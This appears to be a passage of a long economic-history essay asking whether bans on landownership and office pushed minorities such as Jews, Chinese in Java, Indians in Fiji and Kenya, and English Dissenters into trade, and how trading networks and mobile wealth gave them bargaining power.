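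Personal contacts also make some trades pay better for one group than for another. Naked Capitalism's *Social Networks, Ethnicity, and Entrepreneurship* (2015) describes an immigrant who gave up his plans to help a relative run a small trinket shop. It also cites the economist Simon Kuznets, who observed in 1960 that every minority has a narrower range of occupations than the population around it. If he was right, some occupational concentration is normal even without a ban, and only concentration beyond the usual level needs a special explanation.

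The model's most important omission may be skills, which nobody can confiscate. If schooling returned 4.5% a year and lost only 10% of its value in an expulsion, its expected return would be 4.5 − 0.1*h*. Families in the model would then prefer land when the yearly risk of expulsion is below 1.67%, trade between 1.67% and 2.5%, and schooling above 2.5%. On these figures, a high enough risk moves a group out of commerce as well as out of land.

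### The portable human capital hypothesis

In *The Economics of the Diaspora* (1981), Reuven Brenner and Nicholas Kiefer argued that persecuted groups invest in human capital, meaning education and skills, because they can take it with them. If discrimination lowers what a group can earn at home, its members may still gain from education by using it somewhere else. Brenner and Kiefer used this to explain the high level of education among Jews. Chand and Clemens call this explanation partial and controversial.

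Eliezer Ayal and Barry Chiswick disputed the claim that human capital is easier to transfer than other assets, notably in *The Economics of the Diaspora Revisited* (1983). In a footnote to another paper, Chiswick compares legal training with diamonds. A lawyer can take his training across any border but may not be able to use it in a foreign court, whereas he could sell a diamond almost anywhere. Chiswick concludes that an asset must be transferable and saleable, not just portable. His objection is a good one, but it applies to some skills much more than others. A surgeon's training and basic literacy are both worth more abroad than a lawyer's training. Diamonds, like coins, also earn nothing, and a border guard can take them.

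A harder problem is that a group may be both persecuted and well educated without one having caused the other. *Jewish Occupational Selection* (Botticini and Eckstein, 2005) traces Jewish literacy to a religious reform rather than to persecution. Refugees also tend to differ from their new neighbours in ethnicity, language and religion (National Bureau of Economic Research, *Forced Migration Associated with Preference for Education*). Any of these differences might explain why their children stay longer at school.

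### Poles expelled from Kresy

Researchers can use Poland after the Second World War to study the effect of losing a home and property separately from the effect of a land ban. The Soviet Union took over Kresy, the eastern borderlands of pre-war Poland, and the Poles living there had to leave. About three-quarters of them went to the Western Territories, which Poland had just acquired and from which the Germans had been expelled. Other Poles moved there voluntarily from central Poland at the same time. Both groups were ethnically Polish, and neither was short of land, because the territories were largely empty.

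*Forced Migration and Human Capital* (Becker, Grosfeld and colleagues, 2020) compares the descendants of the expelled Poles with other Poles. The first comparison uses a 2015 national survey of about 28,300 people, more than 3,200 of whom had an ancestor from Kresy. Among people of the same age and sex living in the same county, those with a Kresy ancestor had 0.82 more years of schooling, against an average of 11.9. They were 11.2 percentage points more likely to have finished secondary school (the national average was 50%) and 8.8 points more likely to have a degree (the national average was 20%).

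The 1921 census suggests that the people of Kresy were not better educated before the expulsion. Among Roman Catholics, 57.6% in Kresy could read and write, compared with 63.9% in central Poland. The timing also suggests that the expulsion led to more schooling. People with Kresy ancestry born before 1930, who were past school age when they had to move, had slightly less schooling than other Poles, while those born in the 1930s had about 1.3 years more.

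Becker and colleagues then ran their own survey of more than 3,700 people in the Western Territories and asked where each respondent's ancestors had lived in 1939. They could compare people who now live in the same municipality but whose families came from opposite sides of the Kresy border, within 150 kilometres of it. The descendants of families from the eastern side had significantly more schooling. The Allies had considered seven versions of the border in 1943, so some districts could have ended up in either country. Even among families from these contested districts, Kresy ancestry was associated with an extra 0.94 years of schooling.

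The survey answers suggest a change in what people valued. Parents with Kresy ancestry were 8 points more likely to want the highest level of education for their children. They were also 7.6 points less likely to say that material goods were a main condition for success in life. They more often went without possessions they could have afforded, based on a list of 20 that included houses, garden plots and boats. Becker and colleagues found little support for other explanations, such as competition with established residents, higher returns to education, family size and emigration.

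This is fairly strong evidence that losing property can shift a group towards portable investments without any ban. The reason for the shift is less clear. Families may have thought another expulsion was likely, as in the two-asset model, but they may also have become more cautious in general or come to value education for its own sake. The effect is also modest next to the occupational concentration of middleman minorities. The share of graduates was 8.8 percentage points higher, while Jews in Germany in 1925 were five times as likely as other people to work in trade. The Polish study also measured schooling, so it doesn't show that insecurity turns farmers into merchants.

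### Fiji after the coups of 1987

Fiji comes closer to the situation of a restricted minority, because there the danger rose while the existing restrictions on landownership barely changed. In 1987 people of Indian descent made up about half the population. Most were descended from penniless indentured labourers, and on average they were no richer than indigenous Fijians. That year the army, which was mostly indigenous Fijian, overthrew a government that many Indians had supported. A new constitution limited Indians to 27 of the 70 seats in parliament, and the government reserved at least half of all public service posts for indigenous Fijians.

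Skilled Indians left Fiji in large numbers. Between 1986 and 1996, the number of Indians trained in Fiji who had a tertiary qualification and lived in Australia, New Zealand or Canada rose by 5,885, compared with 483 for indigenous Fijians. Emigration alone would have cut the skilled share of the Indian workforce, relative to that of the indigenous Fijian workforce, by about three percentage points. Instead, it rose by a third of a point, because so many young Indians had gone into higher education. The gap in tertiary attainment between the two groups grew from about three points before the coups to more than 11 among people who turned 18 in 1996.

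Chand and Clemens explain this with a model in which discrimination acts like a tax on what educated people earn at home. The tax makes education less worthwhile if nobody can leave, but it can make education more worthwhile if people can try to emigrate. Suppose an extra year of study would add $100 a month to a student's future pay in Fiji and $150 in Australia, but the cost of moving is just high enough to keep her at home. Discrimination then cuts the $100 to $70, and she decides to apply for a visa, with an even chance of getting one. The year of study is now worth $110 on average, half of $150 plus half of $70, so she has more reason to study than before. If her application fails, Fiji has a better-educated worker than it otherwise would.

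The education Indians chose fits this account. Australia's points system rewarded university degrees, especially in fields such as accounting, computing and teaching, but gave no credit for secondary school. By 1991 the Indian enrolment rate in the first year of tertiary education was nine points above the Fijian rate, after years of being about equal to it. Enrolment in the lower forms did not rise comparably. At the University of the South Pacific, the increase in Indian graduates came mostly in faculties whose degrees helped with a visa. This supports Chiswick's point about transferability, since students apparently cared a great deal about which skills another country would accept.

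Chand and Clemens also considered whether Indians studied more because they could not invest in land or business. They found no major seizures of Indian firms, no wave of bankruptcies and no special tax on Indian businesses. The land restrictions applied throughout the period, so they cannot explain the sudden jump in enrolment, though they could have contributed to the three-point gap that existed before the coups. For the same reason, the study cannot show how much Indians would have invested in education if they had been free to buy land.

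## Did bans on land and office cause the specialisation?

The effect of land restrictions is hard to isolate for most of the famous middleman minorities, as it is for the Indians of Fiji. Listing the laws against a group and the trades its members practised doesn't show that the laws caused them to enter those trades.

If a ban on land or office pushed a group into trade, the ban should have come first, similar groups that faced no ban should have stayed in other work, and the concentration should weaken once the ban ends. None of these signs is conclusive on its own. Legislators may ban a group from land because they see it succeeding, and a family that has kept a shop for three generations may continue even when it is free to farm. A ban may also only reinforce an existing specialisation, by pushing a few more people into a trade the group already dominates or by stopping them from leaving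 it.

### The restriction account of Jewish occupations

In the popular account, medieval rulers forbade Jews to own land, guilds kept them out of the crafts, and the Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, which left lending as one of the few occupations open to Jews. Botticini and Eckstein quote the historian Cecil Roth, who in 1938 blamed "the unfortunate circumstances of his history" for making the Jew mainly a town dweller.

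The account is more convincing if it doesn't depend on a formal land ban in every country. In feudal Europe, land often came with duties that a Jew could not easily perform, such as swearing a Christian oath to a lord or serving in his army. Guilds had patron saints and attended mass together, which made it hard for Jews to join. Kings granted Jews charters to lend money and taxed the profits heavily, which gave kings a reason to keep Jews in lending. The threat of expulsion also made land a poor investment even where Jews could buy it, as in the two-asset model. Jews might have been able to avoid any one of these obstacles, but together the obstacles left very few ways to earn a living outside trade and finance.

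England came close to testing this in 1275, when Edward I forbade Jews to lend at interest but allowed them to trade, practise crafts and lease farmland for up to ten years. Few became farmers, and some former lenders turned to dealing in wool and grain. But the permission to lease land was temporary, the guilds stayed closed to Jews, and royal taxes had already ruined many families. Edward expelled the Jews in 1290, so the episode does not show what a lasting change in the law would have done.

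### Botticini and Eckstein's challenge

In *The Chosen Few*, Botticini and Eckstein argue that the restrictions came too late to explain why Jews left farming. They date the main change to between 750 and 900, when they say almost all the Jews of Mesopotamia and Persia, about three-quarters of the world's Jews, moved from farming to the growing towns of the Abbasid Caliphate. The caliphs let non-Muslims own land if they paid the land tax, and did not restrict their occupations.

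The table combines estimates from their earlier paper. They warn that the percentages are rough ranges, since many of their sources contain no numbers.

| Period | Region | Share of Jews in farming | Legal restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 400 | Land of Israel | 80–90% | None until 200; then some on land, slaves and the civil service |
| Before 400 | Mesopotamia | 80–90% | None |
| 400–638 | Land of Israel | 70–80% | Some on land, slaves and the civil service |
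| 400–638 | Mesopotamia | 60–80% | None |
| 638–1170 | Land of Israel | 20–30% | None |
| 638–1170 | Muslim Empire | 10–20% | None |
| 638–1170 | Western Europe | 5–10% | None |

If these estimates are roughly right, the restrictions did not coincide with the move out of farming. Jews in the Land of Israel mostly kept farming under Roman and Byzantine restrictions. In Mesopotamia, where there were no such restrictions, some had already left farming by the fifth and sixth centuries to keep small shops or work in tanning, linen, silk, dyeing and glass.

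The most specific evidence is a change in Jewish debt law. Under the Talmud, a creditor could collect a debt from a dead man's orphans only out of land. In 787 the heads of the two leading academies in Iraq ruled that creditors could take movable property as well, and sent the ruling to Jewish communities abroad. About 45 years later, Rabbi Moses Gaon explained the ruling by saying that most Jews no longer owned land. The academies also answered legal questions from Jews all over the world, and far fewer of the surviving answers concern farming than crafts, trade and lending. The Cairo Geniza, a store of thousands of medieval letters, contracts and wills, mentions few Jewish farmers. But it records Jews buying and owning land, so custom evidently did not stop them from doing so where the law allowed it.

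Botticini and Eckstein add that a ban on owning land need not stop people from farming it. Most non-Jews in the first millennium were tenants, and when the Romans confiscated Jewish farms after the revolts of the first and second centuries, some former owners stayed on as tenants. The Samaritans, a related religious community, also faced discrimination in landownership under the late Roman and early Byzantine empires, but did not become merchants.

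They also find it paradoxical that restrictions should have pushed Jews into more profitable work. This argument is weaker than the others, because their own sources show that Babylonian Jews valued landownership even though they knew that trade paid better. A ban could therefore have pushed into trade people who would have accepted a lower income to own land for security or standing.

#### Why literacy might matter

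Their alternative explanation begins with a religious change. In about 64 CE the high priest Joshua ben Gamla ruled that every district should appoint teachers for boys of six or seven. Six years later the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, and Jewish worship came to centre on reading and studying the Torah instead of sacrifice. The term *am ha-aretz* had meant someone who neglected tithes and ritual purity, but by about 200 it had come to mean a man who could not read the Torah and did not teach it to his sons. Later rabbis ruled that communities should tax their members, including those without children, to pay teachers.

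Schooling was expensive for a farmer and did not increase his harvest. Botticini and Eckstein, in *From Farmers to Merchants, Conversions and Diaspora*, argue that the cost led many families to leave Judaism, which accounts for part of a fall in the Jewish population from 4.5 million to 1.2 million. Those who stayed were increasingly literate. When the caliphs' new towns needed people who could write contracts and keep accounts, these families had a skill that few of their neighbours had. Jewish merchants in distant cities could also write to one another in Hebrew and take disputes to courts that applied the same law.

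This sequence also counts against the portable human capital hypothesis, because in it Jews took up schooling centuries before it brought economic benefits and before the migrations that made portable skills useful.

### Did the farmers really move?

Several critics doubt that ordinary Jewish farmers were as literate as this theory requires. The Jerusalem Post's *The cost benefit model* objects that compulsory schooling was still a rabbinic ideal, not a reality, and The Forward's *What Was Driving Force Behind Jewish History?* finds the evidence for the literacy argument rather thin. A law telling fathers to educate their sons shows what the rabbis wanted, and Botticini and Eckstein acknowledge that there is no evidence that anyone carried out ben Gamla's ruling at once. They rely instead on later debates about teachers' pay and on the many synagogues archaeologists have found from the third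 to sixth centuries. This evidence suggests that schooling spread, but it can't show what share of farmers could read a contract.

The historian Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman raises the more basic objection that most Jewish farmers in Iraq may not have left the land in the eighth century. New Historian's *New Research Explores Jews in Abbasid Baghdad* (2015) reports his reasons. New irrigation and river transport were helping the countryside grow along with the towns, so farming still paid. Most Jewish farmers were poor tenants without the capital to become merchants, and richer ones could expand by absorbing smaller farms. Farmers may be scarce in the records because the surviving documents are mainly legal and mercantile letters. They may also have had few legal questions to send to the academies, because earlier rabbis had already settled much of the law on agriculture.

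Botticini and Eckstein accept that the Geniza papers over-represent townspeople. But they follow the historian Moshe Gil in arguing that this bias cannot explain the academies' answers, because the Mishna and Talmud of earlier centuries are full of farming questions. Moses Gaon's remark that most Jews did not own land doesn't settle the matter, since it would be true of tenant farmers as well as merchants. The reference work reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library also infers that Jews moved to the towns of Abbasid Iraq, but acknowledges that firm evidence is lacking.

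Lieberman (2022), now writing under the shorter name, gives another account in *The Fate of the Jews in the Early Islamic Near East*. Jews at first stayed in the Iraqi countryside after the Islamic conquest, and one chapter, *Jewish Occupational Choice and Urbanization in Iraq* (2022), argues that they kept farming even as the new garrison cities created openings in commerce. Many gradually assimilated into the emerging Islamic society, while a small elite of merchants and communal leaders migrated west and shaped the Jewish communities around the southern Mediterranean.

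On this account, a group could become commercial without many of its members changing jobs. Suppose 90 of a community's 100 families farm and 10 trade. If 80 of the farming families convert to Islam over the next two centuries, the community is left with 10 farming families and 10 trading families. The share in trade has risen from 10% to 50%, although no family has switched from farming to trade. A historian who compared the two dates might look for a law that drove farmers into trade, when conversion alone explains the change.

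The two sides disagree about literacy and about how many farmers moved, but neither finds that a land ban caused the change in Iraq. The case against restriction as the original cause is therefore stronger than the case for literacy.

#### From commerce to moneylending

Europe needs separate evidence, since its Jews may not have come from Iraq. Toch, in *Jewish Demographics and Economics at the Onset of the European Middle Ages*, finds no evidence outside Iberia of a migration from the Islamic world. He describes the Jews of northern France and Germany as having arrived from southern Europe in the ninth and tenth centuries, when town life and commerce were reviving. They still seem to have arrived as townspeople, so a later ban on land could not have taken them out of farming there. The Jerusalem Post's reviewer rejected much of *The Chosen Few* but accepted that Jews were lending and financing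 long-distance trade before Christian law excluded them from agriculture. He credited Toch with having shown this earlier.

Restrictions may still explain why Jews in some regions became so dependent on lending. By the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, lending was the main occupation of Jews in England, France and Germany, while those in Sicily, southern Italy and the Iberian Peninsula still worked in many urban trades. Botticini and Eckstein argue that Jews became lenders because capital, literacy, business networks and reliable courts gave them an advantage in credit markets. But Jews in Sicily could presumably read and enforce contracts too. Something local must explain the difference. Guild rules and royal charters are plausible causes, as is demand for credit.

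Removing restrictions did not send Jews back to farming. In figures from Kuznets that Botticini and Eckstein report, 95 to 99% of Jews in Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union, the United States and Palestine worked in urban, skilled occupations in the early twentieth century. The United States did not forbid Jews to own land, but most of its Jewish immigrants had arrived with urban skills and little farming experience, so old restrictions in Eastern Europe could still have influenced their choice of work. What people did after repeal is therefore weak evidence of how a specialisation began, but it does show that a specialisation can persist after the restrictions end.

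### Land law in Java and Kenya

Colonial governments often wrote down their land restrictions, which makes the order of events easier to establish. In Java, the Chinese had run revenue farms since 1620, so the Agrarian Law of 1870 cannot have led them into that business. They had also entered agriculture when it was open to them, and by the early eighteenth century Chinese entrepreneurs ran most of the sugar mills around Batavia. Dutch rules on residence and travel affected daily trade more than the land law did, but they also came after the first Chinese merchants.

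Siam, now Thailand, is a useful comparison because it was never a colony. Chinese migrants there could travel and settle more freely than in Java and faced no equivalent of the 1870 law until the twentieth century. They too became prominent in trade and revenue farming, but they married into Thai society more easily, and many of their descendants stopped being Chinese in any social sense. The comparison suggests that Dutch law did more to keep the Chinese of Java a separate group than to make them traders.

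Indonesia's agrarian law of 1960 allowed citizens of Chinese descent to own freehold land in most of the country, but Chinese Indonesians remained concentrated in business. This is only limited evidence that the land ban didn't cause their specialisation, because other restrictions tightened as that one ended. The government had just barred foreign nationals, a category that included many Chinese, from keeping shops in rural areas, which drove families into the cities. Officials also continued to limit Chinese Indonesians' entry to the army and civil service.

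In Kenya, the British reserved the best farmland, the White Highlands, for Europeans. The Colonial Secretary, Lord Elgin, confirmed in 1908 that officials would not normally grant land there to Indians, and a 1915 ordinance let the governor veto land sales between races. By then, Indian merchants had been trading on the East African coast for generations, and had financed caravans and collected customs for the sultans of Zanzibar. Others opened shops along the Uganda Railway as it moved inland. About 32,000 labourers came from India to build the railway, but fewer than 7,000 stayed. Most later arrivals paid their own passage, and many went to work for a relative who already had a shop.

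The reservation covered only part of the colony. Indians could buy plots in towns and farm in some lowland areas, and a small number grew sugar cane near Lake Victoria. Neighbouring Tanganyika, which Britain took over from Germany after the First World War, had no equivalent of the White Highlands, and Indian investors bought some of the former German estates. Most Indians there still worked in commerce. This suggests that the Kenyan ban mainly affected successful families with money to invest, rather than the larger number who had come to keep shops. In Nairobi, many of those families bought urban buildings, which, like farms, could not be moved.

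Kenya opened the Highlands to all races shortly before independence in 1963. Within a few years, the new government was using trade licences to push Indian shopkeepers out of business. Indian families could now legally buy farms, but they had good reason to doubt that they would be allowed to keep them. Even if few of them bought farms, that would not show that the old ban had no effect.

### English Dissenters

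Dissenters were English Protestants who would not conform to the Church of England. The Corporation Act of 1661 and the Test Act of 1673 excluded them from town government and Crown office unless they took communion in an Anglican church. Oxford would not admit them and Cambridge would not give them degrees. They could still buy land, so their history lets us study exclusion from office without a land ban.

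Many Dissenters did well in business. Quaker families founded the banks that became Barclays and Lloyds, and another Quaker family, the Darbys, transformed iron-making at Coalbrookdale. This fits Weber's argument about political exclusion. Exclusion also led Dissenters to found their own academies, some of which taught science, modern languages and bookkeeping. The law may therefore have helped them into business partly by keeping them away from the universities.

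The timing fits Weber's argument less well. Dissent was already popular among town craftsmen and tradesmen when Parliament passed these laws. The laws also changed who remained a Dissenter. A country gentleman who wanted to be a magistrate could conform to the Church of England, and over time many landed families did. A cloth merchant gave up less by remaining a Dissenter. As with Lieberman's Jewish farmers, the group could have become more commercial because landed families left it.

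The exclusion was also incomplete. Some Dissenters took Anglican communion once a year to qualify for office, and from the 1720s Parliament regularly passed acts protecting officeholders who had not. Quakers found these loopholes harder to use because they refused to swear oaths. They were also the best-known Dissenting bankers, as we should expect if exclusion mattered. But Quakers also had strict rules about honest dealing and debt, and close ties between local meetings, which were useful in banking regardless of whether Quakers could hold office.

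Protestants with similar beliefs also prospered where they held power. The Puritans of New England ran their own colonies and still produced a large merchant class. English Catholics faced harsher exclusion from office than Dissenters did, and a law of 1699 forbade them to buy land, but the Catholic gentry mostly stayed on their estates, often using Protestant trustees as nominees. Exclusion from office probably encouraged some Dissenters to go into business, but it didn't determine the choice. Few of them were middlemen in the narrow sense, either. The Darbys, for example, owned furnaces, which are about as hard to move as farmland.

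### Japanese farmers in California

If any laws clearly pushed a group into commerce, California's land laws should have. Most Japanese immigrants there had started as farm labourers, and thousands had become tenants or owners. A 1913 law barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship", which in practice meant Asian immigrants, from buying farmland and limited their leases to three years. A 1920 ballot measure banned the leases too, and in 1923 the legislature extended the ban to sharecropping.

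The acreage under recorded Japanese control fell sharply in the 1920s, although crop prices had also collapsed after the First World War. Some families moved to the cities and opened shops, as Portes and Manning note, but many kept farming. Children born in the United States were citizens, so parents bought land in their names. Others used white nominees, formed companies, or worked as the "manager" of a farm they had previously leased. White landowners often cooperated because Japanese tenants paid good rents. In 1940, agriculture was still the largest employer of Japanese people on the West Coast, and Japanese growers produced a large share of California's vegetables and berries.

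Whether this counts as a middleman specialisation depends on the definition. In their 1980 study of Japanese Americans, Bonacich and Modell defined the category by self-employment, so they included the farms. David O'Brien and Stephen Fugita examined how well the middleman concept fitted these growers in a 1982 article. If a middleman is someone who trades, lends or acts as a broker, strawberry growers weren't middlemen, though their buyers often were. In Los Angeles, Japanese growers sold through Japanese wholesalers, who supplied Japanese-run fruit stands, so farming and commerce supported each other.

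A ban that drove the growers off the land would therefore have reduced the traders' supply. A simple channeling account predicts the opposite, that every family leaving farming strengthens the group's position in trade. The land laws seem to have changed how families held land more than what they did for a living. The effect of repeal is hard to judge because the American government interned the Japanese population of the West Coast in 1942, and most families had lost their prewar farms and shops by the time California's courts and voters ended the land laws in the 1950s.

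### Specialisation without a ban

A minority might specialise even if the law treated everyone alike. *Social Discrimination and Occupational Specialization* (Mandorff 2005) models a minority and a majority that are equally able and trade freely with each other, but socialise only within their own group. A merchant does better when more of his friends are merchants, because they tell him about changes in supply and demand, and because merchants are less likely to break contracts with people they will meet socially.

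Let the minority have *n* members and the majority *N*, with shares *x* and *X* of them working as merchants. If θ is the productivity of a merchant, which rises with the share of merchants among his friends, the total output of merchants is:

*xn*θ(*x*) + *XN*θ(*X*)

Suppose there are 100 people in the minority and 900 in the majority, and the economy needs 50 merchants. Each merchant's output is one unit plus the share of his friends who are merchants.

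- If all 50 come from the minority, half of each merchant's friends are merchants. Each produces 1.5 units, and the total is 75.
- If all 50 come from the majority, only 5.6% of each merchant's friends are merchants, and the total is about 52.8.
- If both groups supply merchants in proportion to their size, the share is 5% in each group, and the total is 52.5.

The minority is better at trade here only because it is small and keeps to itself. Whether being small helps depends on how many merchants the economy needs. With these numbers, the majority has the advantage once the economy needs more than 500. If it needed 900, for example, the majority could supply them all and would have the denser network.

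Mandorff's result describes the most productive arrangement, and real economies don't always reach it. The model also takes the social separation as given. Laws that confine a minority to its own quarter or forbid intermarriage could create that separation, and so encourage specialisation without restricting property or occupation. In Java, the separate quarters may have done more to encourage specialisation than the land law did.

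Mandorff later developed the model with the economist William Kerr, and they tested it on the 2000 American census. They measured how much self-employed men in each of 77 immigrant groups clustered in particular industries. They measured isolation by the share of people who married within the group, using a separate sample of people who had arrived as children. Groups that were one standard deviation smaller were 0.63 standard deviations more concentrated, and groups with one standard deviation more marriage within the group were 0.52 standard deviations more concentrated. The smallest and most isolated groups were 2.5 standard deviations more concentrated than the largest and least isolated.

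In the published version of Kerr and Mandorff's paper, Gujarati-speaking Indians were 84 times as concentrated in running motels as other immigrant groups, and Koreans were 34 times as concentrated in dry cleaning. The working paper put the Gujarati figure at 108, so these ratios are sensitive to the method of calculation. The pattern is quite different for large groups. In Mandorff's earlier figures, 101,122 Mexican immigrants were employees in American hotels and only 784 were self-employed hoteliers, while 4,195 Gujarati speakers were employees and 3,988 were self-employed.

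Clustering could also cause isolation, since people who work together may marry each other's relatives. Kerr and Mandorff therefore predicted each group's isolation in 2000 from its marriage rates in the United States in 1980, and then from its marriage rates in Britain in 1991. Isolation still predicted clustering, somewhat more strongly with the British figures. This makes reverse causation less likely but does not rule out a third factor, such as a strong tradition of family business, which might lead a group to marry within itself and run shops in both countries.

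Kerr and Mandorff also found that people earned more when a larger share of their group worked in the same industry. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with about 5% more income, after allowing for education, location, industry and other differences. They take this as evidence against discrimination as the main cause, because a group that discrimination had forced into a niche should not earn more there. I doubt that this follows. Employers might refuse to hire Koreans as engineers, and a Korean engineer who turned to dry cleaning might still earn more if many other Koreans worked in the trade.

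The census results show that extreme specialisation can arise without a land ban, since no American law in 2000 kept Gujaratis from buying farms.

### Excluded groups that did not become traders

Most groups that rulers kept off the land did not become merchants. South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 barred black South Africans from buying or leasing land outside reserves that covered about 7% of the country. Most who lost access to land became wage labourers on white farms, in mines and in towns, which was largely what the law's supporters wanted. In the Transvaal, a law of 1885 had already barred Asians from owning land outside areas the government chose for them, yet many Indians there ran shops.

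Indians and Africans faced similar land rules with very different resources. Many of the Indian shopkeepers came from merchant families in Gujarat, or worked for such families, and could get stock on credit from Indian wholesalers in Durban. Few Africans could get commercial credit. Pass laws restricted their movement, and officials could refuse them licences to trade in towns. They were also the majority, so they lacked the small, dense network in Mandorff's model.

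Lack of money was an obstacle in other cases too. A growing town nearby would not have been enough to turn the poor tenants in Iraq whom Ackerman-Lieberman discusses into merchants. A shopkeeper needs stock before he has customers, and unless he has savings, someone must supply it on credit. The Samaritans' case is harder to explain, because little evidence survives about their wealth or contacts. Botticini and Eckstein would point to literacy, since the Samaritans did not accept the Mishna and stayed outside the rabbis' schooling.

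### How much did restriction contribute?

Bans on land and office can contribute to a minority's specialisation in trade, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. How much a ban contributes depends on what people could do when it was imposed. A ban on buying land affects only people who would otherwise have wanted land and could have afforded it. Whether they then turn to trade depends on whether they can get started in it.

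Suppose a ban on owning land stops 30 families in each of two communities from buying farms. In the first, 24 families can get goods on credit from relatives, so they become shopkeepers and the other six become labourers. In the second, only three families can get credit, so three become shopkeepers and 27 become labourers. A study of middleman minorities would include the first community and probably overlook the second, which is one reason bans seem to explain specialisation better than they do.

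Credit is probably the most important of these prior capacities, because it can substitute for savings. Contacts in other towns matter nearly as much, since a trader needs suppliers and news of prices. Literacy helps with long-distance trade and lending, but a pedlar can manage without much of it. The group also needs permission to trade and travel. If a government bars it from both land and trade, its members will become labourers, however well connected they are.

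Bans seem to have affected how long specialisation lasted and how narrow it became more than how it began. The best evidence is the dependence on lending in northern Europe and the continued separateness of the Chinese in Java. Exclusion from office had a weaker effect on occupations, because few people in any group could expect an official career. Nobody has measured how much of a middleman minority's concentration in commerce resulted from legal restrictions, and the surviving records are probably inadequate for doing so in any case before the twentieth century.

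## Does a commercial role give the minority power?

Success in commerce can bring a minority a high income, a large share of the market, and bargaining power with rulers who want its money or services. But making or enforcing the law usually requires office or votes, and many rich minorities had neither.

Lionel de Rothschild, a Jewish banker in London, was rich and dealt with ministers long before he could vote in Parliament. In 1847 his firm helped the British government raise £8 million for famine relief in Ireland. The City of London elected him to the House of Commons that year, but he could not take his seat, because the oath for new members contained the words "on the true faith of a Christian". Parliament changed the rules only in 1858, after voters had re-elected him several times.

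### How networks make money

A merchant who sends goods abroad must trust somebody there to sell them and send back the money. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, studied how the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, dealt with this problem. Using their letters from the Cairo Geniza, he argued that they formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, shared news about who had cheated, and refused to employ a cheat even if they had not been cheated themselves.

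A simplified example shows why this saves money. Suppose an agent with ten working years left could steal 100 dinars from the merchant who employs him. To keep him honest, the merchant pays him a yearly premium above what he could earn in other work. If he could find a new employer a year after stealing, he would lose only one year's premium, so the premium must be at least 100 dinars. If no member of the coalition would ever hire him again, he would lose ten years' premium, so 10 dinars a year is enough.

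Each merchant also has a selfish reason to join the boycott. An honest agent would lose ten years of work if he stole, but a known cheat would lose only his job with the one merchant willing to hire him. If that job lasts two years, the merchant must pay him a premium of 50 dinars a year to deter theft, five times the premium an honest agent needs.

According to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, Greif also thought it crucial that a Maghribi trader could be another man's employer in one venture and his agent in the next. Anyone who cheated as an agent would therefore have trouble finding people to handle his own goods honestly.

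*A Theory of the Ethnically Homogeneous Middleman Group* (Landa 2016, first published in 1981) makes a similar argument about Chinese traders in Southeast Asia. Landa interviewed Chinese rubber dealers in Singapore and Malaysia, most of whom spoke Hokkien. They graded their trading partners by closeness, from near relatives through clansmen and people from the same village in China to non-Chinese. They gave credit to those they trusted and wanted cash from strangers. A dealer who knew a trader's home village also knew whom to ask about him and whom to complain to if he didn't pay.

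Landa sees such a network as a substitute for contract law. Wickström and Landa add in *Interethnic relations, informal trading networks, and social integration* that these groups are common in less developed economies where contracts are hard to enforce. If the groups succeed because their networks replace contract law, better courts should reduce their advantage, since anyone could then lend to a stranger and sue him if he didn't repay.

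Historians dispute whether the Maghribi coalition ever existed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that none of the examples offered as evidence shows a coalition, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders had a network of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements informally. Greif answered an early version of their paper in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). He analyzed all the available primary sources quantitatively and concluded that courts played only a marginal role. He also objected that his critics repeatedly cited legal actions that had nothing to do with trade.

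Letters may never settle whether the coalition existed. They would mention few boycotts if it never existed, but also if it did and fear of a boycott kept nearly every agent from cheating. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the traders were less independent, because they relied more heavily on judges, whom a hostile ruler could influence or replace.

On either account, the network could not protect the traders from a change in the law. Reason reports that a later ruler forbade non-Muslims to trade between Egypt and the Far East. The Maghribis lost their special role and merged into the wider Jewish community.

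### The power to leave

In *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), the economist Albert Hirschman revived Montesquieu's argument that movable wealth restrains rulers. Montesquieu believed that medieval Jews had invented the bill of exchange, a written order to pay money in another city, to protect their wealth from greedy princes. Merchants could then send money abroad without a trace, so princes had to govern more moderately if they wanted to keep it in their territory. Historians no longer accept this account of the bill's origin, but the argument about rulers doesn't depend on it.

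Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, made a similar argument with a formal model. A government that wants revenue may do better by bargaining with taxpayers, and it may adopt policies that taxpayers prefer so that they are more willing to pay. Taxpayers with more mobile assets can get a better bargain.

Suppose landowners and merchants each have 1,000 guilders of taxable income. A ruler who takes 30% from the landowners collects 300 guilders, because they cannot move their fields. If he takes 30% from the merchants, half their business moves to the next port and he collects only 150. At 20% they all stay and he collects 200. The merchants offer to stay at 25% if he sets up a court for commercial disputes. He gains 50 guilders minus the cost of the court, and the merchants gain if the court is worth more to them than the extra 50 guilders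 in tax.

The merchants can strike this bargain only if they can move elsewhere. If the next port refused to admit them, the ruler could take 30% and lose nothing. They also need permission to leave with their property. Prospect's *The overseas Chinese* (1998) describes the Ho family, who fled Burma in 1964 with a single wristwatch after the government had confiscated everything else. They later built a business empire in Thailand, so they presumably still had their skills. But those skills had given them no leverage over a government that was trying to get rid of private business.

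The ruler must also need the revenue. The Dutch in Java stopped needing Chinese opium farmers once a state monopoly could earn more. A ruler who needs the money may still want something else more, as Amin apparently did when he expelled Uganda's Asians at great cost to the economy.

When a threat to leave does work, the result may be a private favour instead of a general right. Moore finds that tax bargaining in poorer countries mostly happens out of public view, as when a large company negotiates its bill with a minister. Silve, in *Democratic spillovers*, sets out the argument that democracy emerged only where representative bodies spoke for the owners of the more mobile assets. But Silve also describes the opposite view, that open capital markets can help an elite strengthen its hold on power, because its members can move their money abroad and have less reason to govern well. A minority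 with no place in the representative body can still threaten to leave, but it has to negotiate privately.

### Thailand's "pariah entrepreneurs"

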